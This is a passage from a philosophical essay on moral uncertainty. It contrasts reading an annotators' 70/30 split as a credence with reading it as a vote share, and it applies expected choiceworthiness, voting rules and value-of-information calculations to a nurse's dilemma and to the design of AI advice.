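Fazelpour and Fleisher's view also conflicts with premise 2 if that premise means that annotators are equally reliable. One of their examples is an evaluator who notices a subtle privacy risk because she knows about other datasets that an attacker could combine with the model's output. If 19 colleagues miss the risk, majority voting discards her finding, and distribution matching gives it a weight of 5 percent. Her finding deserves far more weight because of what she knows. They also say that not every minority position is worth preserving, and that belonging to a marginalised group does not by itself give someone the relevant insight.

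They therefore recommend collecting people's reasons and letting annotators respond to one another. One of the 30 who defend the nurse might explain that early screening would probably save the sister's life. The other annotators could then consider this reason, which they could not have learned from a vote of "not wrong" alone.

How to present a split also depends partly on the merits of each side. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest a balanced presentation when competing views are equally justified, and a proportional one when there is a justified consensus, to avoid amplifying outliers. If the two positions on the nurse are equally justified, each should get half the space, even though the vote is 70 to 30. A developer who follows this advice has to assess the arguments first.

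A perspectivist could still insist on proportional representation for reasons of political fairness. Fazelpour and Fleisher set political reasons aside without rejecting them, so their argument does not defeat hers. But it does show that she may lose useful knowledge if she keeps only the vote share.

### If each verdict is true from its own standpoint

The strong form of perspectivism offers a more radical way to avoid moral uncertainty. Perhaps both groups are right, the 70 from a standpoint that puts promises first and the 30 from one that puts preventing harm first. Then nobody is mistaken, and there may seem to be nothing to be unsure about.

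But the nurse must either warn the sister or stay silent. If she is told that warning is wrong by one standard and permissible by another, she still has to know whether her own standard, her profession's, the patient's or the sister's applies to her. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that her profession's standards govern the case and 0.5 that the family's do. She is 80 percent confident that warning is wrong by her profession's standards and 30 percent confident that it is wrong by the family's. Her credence that warning would be wrong is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. She is uncertain even though she accepts that each standard yields its own truths, and the calculation doesn't use the annotators' 70 percent.

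A thorough relativist could object that no neutral fact settles which standpoint governs. On this view, the nurse should consult her own standards and can be unsure only about what they imply. That is consistent, and it removes one kind of uncertainty. But a hospital ethics committee or a developer writing one rule for many people must first choose whose standards to consult. If no fact settles that choice, someone must defend it to the people who lose out. The political argument for representation may help with that defence, but it does not depend on relativism.

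Making correctness relative to groups raises a further difficulty, because groups are divided too. If half of patients' relatives condemn the nurse and half do not, it is unclear what the correct answer for relatives is. The relativist could let the majority of each group decide, but then dissenters are mistaken by definition, which is what perspectivists wanted to avoid. Or she could divide the groups further until the members of each agree. Correctness would then eventually be relative to each individual, and the 70/30 split would only be a count of how many people hold each view.

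### How lay people interpret a split

Ordinary people may also respond to disagreement in either of these ways. Someone who hears that the public is split 70/30 on the nurse might become less sure of their own verdict, or might keep it and conclude that the question has no single right answer.

Psychologists usually study the second response by describing a disagreement and asking whether someone must be wrong. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes one such study, in which John and Fred disagree about whether an act is morally bad. Participants said either that one of them had to be wrong (the objectivist answer) or that possibly neither was wrong (the relativist answer). They did not overwhelmingly choose the objectivist answer, and those more open to experience were more likely to give the relativist one.

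The philosopher James Beebe reports that participants in Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley's 2008 research treated ethical statements as more objective than statements about convention or taste, and almost as objective as scientific ones, though answers varied considerably between people and between issues. In Goodwin and Darley's 2012 paper, *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*, participants saw condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than claims about good acts, and they saw a moral claim as more objective when they thought more people agreed with it.

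*Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014) notes that the answers also depend on whether the people who disagree are similar to each other. A participant might insist that one of two British nurses who disagree about a promise must be wrong, yet hesitate to say so of people from very different societies. Moss et al. (2025) discuss evidence that individuals are objectivists about some moral issues and relativists about others, and that they disagree about which issues are which. The 100 annotators therefore may not all have had the same kind of question in mind when they judged the nurse.

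People might link perceived agreement with objectivity because they infer that a claim is objective when others accept it, or because they assume that others accept a claim that seems objective. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report several experiments indicating that people do infer universal truth from consensus. They also argue that consensus can be evidence of universal truth, so the inference may be reasonable.

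For example, suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that the question about the nurse has a single right answer. She thinks that a split as wide as 70/30 occurs on 20 percent of questions that have one, and on 60 percent of questions that don't. After she sees the vote, her credence should fall to 0.25, but she has learned nothing yet about which answer would be right if there is one.

In the final study by Ayars and Nichols, people who rejected universal moral truth still regarded highly atypical positions as mistaken. Such a person might say that both sides can be right when opinion on the nurse splits 70/30, but that the minority is wrong when it splits 98/2. This view is moderate and perhaps natural, but it would have counted against the first abolitionists, because few people shared their position.

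People sometimes also become less sure, as some participants did in the experiment that showed them how many Reddit users disagreed. That experiment measured how firmly people held their verdicts, whereas studies of objectivity measure what people think a disagreement implies. To find out which response is more common, researchers could ask annotators, before and after showing them the 70/30 vote on the nurse, how confident they are in their own verdict and whether anyone who disagrees must be mistaken. An annotator whose confidence falls from 90 to 70 percent, and who still thinks that one side must be wrong, has become more uncertain, while one who stays at 90 percent but now says that neither side need be wrong has moved toward relativism.

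## Deciding and advising with a credence or with a vote share

Suppose the nurse has not yet decided whether to warn the sister. Her credence is 0.7 that warning would be wrong and 0.3 that staying silent would be wrong. She rates the moral badness of breaking a promise she should have kept at 1, and that of leaving the sister in danger when she should have spoken at 5. The expected badness of warning is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the expected badness of silence is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. By this calculation she should warn the sister, even though she thinks warning is probably wrong.

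MacAskill and colleagues call this way of deciding "maximising expected choiceworthiness" and defend it as the default under moral uncertainty. Under a simpler rule, the nurse would do whatever is most likely to be permissible, which here means staying silent. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the simpler rule leaves out how much is at stake. But the expected choiceworthiness calculation depends heavily on the stakes the nurse assumes. If wrongly staying silent had a badness of 2 instead of 5, its expected badness would be 0.6 and she should keep the secret. MacAskill and colleagues accept that moral theories do not always share a scale for such comparisons.

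### Putting votes into the sum

Now suppose a hospital is writing a rule for all its nurses and has no credence of its own. It polls 100 people, of whom 70 say warning relatives would be wrong and 30 say silence would be wrong. If it multiplies 70 by 1 and 30 by 5, it gets 70 against warning and 150 against silence, so it tells its nurses to warn relatives.

The arithmetic is the same, but it now implies that the strong objection of 30 people should outweigh the milder objection of 70. A hospital that gave each person one equal vote would choose silence. Either way, the hospital is deciding how much each person's view should count, and it would have to defend that decision as fair or legitimate to the people who lose.

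The figure of 5 also means something different in each calculation. In the nurse's, it is her judgment of how bad silence would be if silence were wrong. In the hospital's, it might be the 30 people's own rating, which they could exaggerate to get their way. MacAskill and colleagues point out that there is no risk of moral theories misreporting their rankings.

The original poll would not even give the hospital the votes it needs. An annotator who labels the warning "not wrong" may think the nurse was free to warn or stay silent. If all 30 think so, nobody objects to silence, and the hospital's sum counts nothing against it.

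The hospital could instead treat the votes as evidence about which act is wrong. If the voters are independent and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, a 70–30 vote makes it almost certain that warning is wrong. The expected wrongness of silence is then close to zero, so the hospital should tell its nurses to keep the secret, whereas using the same 100 votes as weights favours warning.

Robinson argues that designers of AI systems should choose between evidence and compromise by weighing the moral risks of each. Some current methods may fail as both. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced verdicts lack both sufficient epistemic justification and political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree, according to a research group's summary of their article (MINT, *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, 2025).

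### When a small minority decides

The difference matters most when a few people hold a view with very high stakes. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define a credence as the extent to which a society advocates an ethical theory. They imagine a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are at home.

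Nearly all of the people the robot serves are utilitarians, so it gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.99 and a duty-based theory a weight of 0.01. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, because the robot can expect to save two people on the left and one on the right. Under the duty-based theory, the robot must save the person it can see is dying, so the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right.

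Szabo and colleagues object that this undermines the democratic reason for including several ethical views. The objection is strong if the weights represent people, because 1 percent of them have overruled the other 99 percent, but if the weights are one person's credences, nobody has been overruled. She may be taking precautions against a small chance of doing something terrible, although Newberry and Ord consider such sensitivity to unlikely theories an important objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness.

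Szabo and colleagues propose several alternatives, including one that scores each action by its weighted median instead of its weighted average. Under this rule, the robot goes to the left-hand room. The nurse's decision would also be reversed, because a view with a weight of 0.7 sets the median for both of her options, and on that view there is nothing wrong with silence.

### Which compromises people prefer

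Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people which compromises seemed best to them and compared two formulas for combining the interests of groups. The utilitarian sum adds up each group's benefit, weighted by the group's size. The Nash product multiplies the benefits, so a proposal scores badly if it leaves any group with very little.

Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one example, a proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another cut it by $51 for everyone. The sum of the cuts favours the unequal proposal, 203 to 153, while their product favours the equal one, 132,651 to 10,201.

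How often the formulas lead to different proposals depends on which benefit values are possible. They did so in about 17 percent of scenarios with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101, but in only about 0.8 percent (162 of 19,657) of scenarios where every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The main experiment used 18 of those 162 scenarios and 11 in which the formulas agreed. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts.

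When the formulas gave different results, 54 percent of answers from people who saw no chart matched the Nash product, and 17 percent matched the sum. Guessing would have given 33 percent for each. Among people who saw charts, 67 to 76 percent of answers matched the product. The highest figure came from people shown a bar chart designed to make the total benefit easy to see, which should have favored the sum if it favored either formula.

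The researchers also tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, which favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when both formulas chose the same proposal, GPT-4 picked it reliably more often than chance in only one of four conditions.

The choice of formula could matter for the hospital's rule. Suppose 90 people object to warning and 10 to silence, with the same costs of 1 and 5. The total cost is 90 for warning and 50 for silence, so the sum favours silence. To use the product, the hospital has to turn costs into benefits, for instance by subtracting each cost from 6. The product then narrowly favours warning, because silence leaves the 10 people with the lowest possible score. Subtracting from a number other than 6 could change this result.

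Moore and colleagues point out that the same formulas can combine the preferences of several groups or the conflicting values of one person, though not necessarily under the same assumptions. Their participants, all adults in the United States, judged only the group version, and the proposals offered things like cheaper or quicker medical care. The study is good evidence that these people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but it doesn't show how the nurse should handle her own doubts. The 54 percent is itself a vote share, and someone could accept the finding and still defend the sum as fairer.

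### Theories that vote

Some theories of moral uncertainty are modeled on elections, which can make the two uses of 0.7 hard to tell apart. MacAskill (2016) developed the comparison in *Normative uncertainty as a voting problem*, and MacAskill and colleagues based a chapter of their book on it. They treat each moral theory as a voter whose influence is proportional to a person's credence in it, so a theory with a credence of 0.7 has as much influence as 70 voters in 100.

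They use voting rules because some moral theories rank acts without measuring how much worse one is than another. Kant's theory, as they read it, ranks murder as worse than lying but doesn't measure the difference. Nobody can calculate an expected value from such a theory, but a voting rule needs only the rankings.

In one of their examples, Julia is a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. Her credence is divided among three theories:

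| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A duty-based theory | 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

If Julia followed only the theory she thinks most likely, she would convict a man she believes to be innocent. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule, which scores each option under a theory as the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. When these scores are weighted by her credence in each theory, a retrial gets 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. Julia should therefore order a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

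The scores would be the same if 35, 34 and 31 members of a panel of 100 held these three views. But the panel would need a reason to think the Borda rule treats its members fairly, while Julia is dealing only with her own doubts. If a good argument lowers her credence in utilitarianism from 0.35 to 0.10, she should reduce that theory's influence, but a chairman who heard the same argument would have no right to take votes away from the panel's utilitarians.

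Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use credences in both senses. They give two theories credences of 0.5 each because half of a population prefers each one, and a footnote adds that credences may also express an individual's confidence. They then argue that a robot should give less weight to a theory it cannot apply well. A small robot in a burning building has no time to predict distant consequences accurately, so it should rely less on consequentialism, even if most people prefer that theory.

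Reducing a theory's weight when the robot predicts poorly makes sense if the weights measure how far to trust each theory's advice. It is harder to justify if they measure people's claims to be heard, since a slow processor is no reason to give half the public fewer votes. Szabo and Modgil could reply that consequentialists themselves wouldn't want the robot to act on bad predictions. But their method reduces a theory's weight separately for each action, and they prove that it can favour an action that every theory ranks below another. A single reasoner might accept this if she distrusted one of the estimates, but if the weights are votes, the robot would be overruling a unanimous public.

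### What more inquiry is worth

Someone who is uncertain can benefit from learning more. If the nurse could learn for certain which act was wrong, she would avoid both mistakes, and her expected loss would fall from 0.7 to zero. She should therefore accept a loss of up to 0.7 to learn the answer, such as the harm from delaying her decision by a few days.

Real advisers are fallible, so suppose an ethics committee gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whichever act is wrong. If the nurse follows its advice, she wrongly warns with probability 0.07 and wrongly stays silent with probability 0.03. Her expected loss is 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × 5, or 0.22, so consulting the committee is worth 0.48. If the committee is right only 60 percent of the time, she should warn the sister whatever it advises, so its advice is worth nothing. She should let the advice change her decision only if the committee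 is right more than about 68 percent of the time.

MacAskill and colleagues make similar calculations for a foundation with $10 million to give. Its leader can pay for malaria prevention or for a campaign to move hens out of cages, and has a credence of only 0.01 that improving hens' lives matters enough morally to make the campaign the better choice. Knowing for certain whether it does would be worth up to $3.7 million. Investigating the philosophical literature would be worth about $2.3 million if the leader thought the literature was right 90 percent of the time, but nothing at 70 percent, because she would then fund malaria prevention whatever she read. The figures are invented, but the example shows that even a small moral doubt can justify a lot of research when the stakes are high.

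A hospital may gain much less from further inquiry if people are firmly divided over values. If the 70 and the 30 have already considered the arguments, another year of discussion might not change the vote. After four days of information and debate, the New Zealand jury on assisted dying was less uncertain but more divided. Robinson accepts that deliberation may produce agreement or better-informed views, but says people will still need another method for handling any disagreement that remains.

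More polling would not help the hospital much either. With the two possible mistakes weighted 1 and 5, the calculation favours warning unless more than about 83 percent of people object to it. If a sample of 100 splits 70/30, the true share is probably within nine points of 70 percent, so asking ten thousand more would be unlikely to change the rule. The hospital might do better to look for an option both groups could accept, such as asking patients to agree before testing that staff may warn relatives at serious risk.

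### Giving one answer or sampling

A model that gives advice could always give the answer in which it has more credence, or it could vary its answers in proportion to its credences. Suppose it has a well-calibrated credence of 0.7 that an act is wrong. If it answers "wrong" 70 percent of the time and "not wrong" otherwise, its chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. If it always answers "wrong", its chance is 70 percent.

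Sampling is also a poor way to advise the nurse when one mistake is worse than the other. A model that recommends silence 70 percent of the time and warning 30 percent of the time has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 1.26, while one that always recommends warning has an expected loss of 0.7. Two nurses who describe the same case to the sampling model could also get opposite advice by chance.

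Researchers who want a model to simulate a population need to sample its answers. A model that always outputs "wrong" would leave out the 30 people who disagree, and a survey tested on it would look unanimous. Here 0.7 is the share of the simulated people who answer "wrong", so an output of "not wrong" is not a mistake.

Chance can have a place even in one person's moral decision. Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament inside the decision-maker's head, where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Newberry and Ord favour this voting rule partly because it stops the majority from dominating minorities. In the nurse's parliament, 70 delegates who oppose warning could still lose to the other 30, so they have a reason to offer a compromise. The two sides might agree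 that the nurse should ask the patient again for permission, and warn the sister only if the patient refuses. A model that just samples between "warn" and "stay silent" would never produce this compromise.

### Showing people how others voted

A developer could avoid choosing an answer by telling the nurse that 70 of 100 people think warning is wrong, but the figure may still influence her. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* reports an experiment on how people react to such figures, which measured disagreement and certainty separately.

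The researchers collected 54,827 Reddit users' judgments on 135 everyday dilemmas. They defined controversy as the share of verdicts on the less popular side, from 0 for full agreement to 0.5 for an even split, and group certainty as the share of comments on each side that sounded certain. They used a language model to classify the comments. Group certainty measures how people write, so it is only a rough guide to how confident they are.

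When the minority was smaller than about 30 percent, the majority usually sounded more certain. Closer to an even split, either side could sound more certain. So a reader who knows only that opinion is split 55/45 can't tell which side is more certain, or whether either side is certain.

Each of the 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence in each judgment. The researchers randomly assigned them to see how opinion was divided, how certain each side was, both or neither. Participants then gave their verdict and confidence again. The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident.

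| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty only | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy only | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The percentages for strengthening leave out people who were already at maximum confidence, so the two columns are not directly comparable. But all three displays increased both kinds of change.

The effect of seeing the vote depended on whether a participant agreed with the majority. Among people who saw only controversy, 27.3 percent of judgments weakened when most Reddit users disagreed with them, compared with 7.9 percent when most agreed. One participant wrote that a nearly even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way", while another dismissed other people's opinions altogether.

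Among people who saw only certainty, 18.5 percent of judgments weakened when their own side sounded less certain than the other, compared with 5.3 percent when it sounded at least as certain. When participants saw both kinds of information, relative certainty still made a clear difference to those in the majority. Among those in the minority, 20.3 percent of judgments weakened when their side sounded less certain and 18.1 percent when it sounded at least as certain, a difference that could be due to chance.

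A vote share on a screen therefore influences users, even if the developer intends it only to represent the public. Some users will treat it as a reason to change their minds, and others will become surer because people share their view. Developers should at least say who voted and make clear that the percentage is not the probability that an act is wrong. They could also show how certain each side sounded, as the researchers suggest, although that information influences people too. Giving the main reasons on each side might help users more, but the experiment did not test this.

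It also did not test whether people's judgments improved. The dilemmas had no agreed answers to check against, and the researchers measured only immediate reactions. They note that confidence among like-minded people could help a minority keep a well-founded view or protect a mistaken one from correction. Seeing the vote might prompt a nurse who had overlooked the patient's interests to reconsider, but in a slaveholding society it might also have made an early abolitionist doubt that slavery was wrong.
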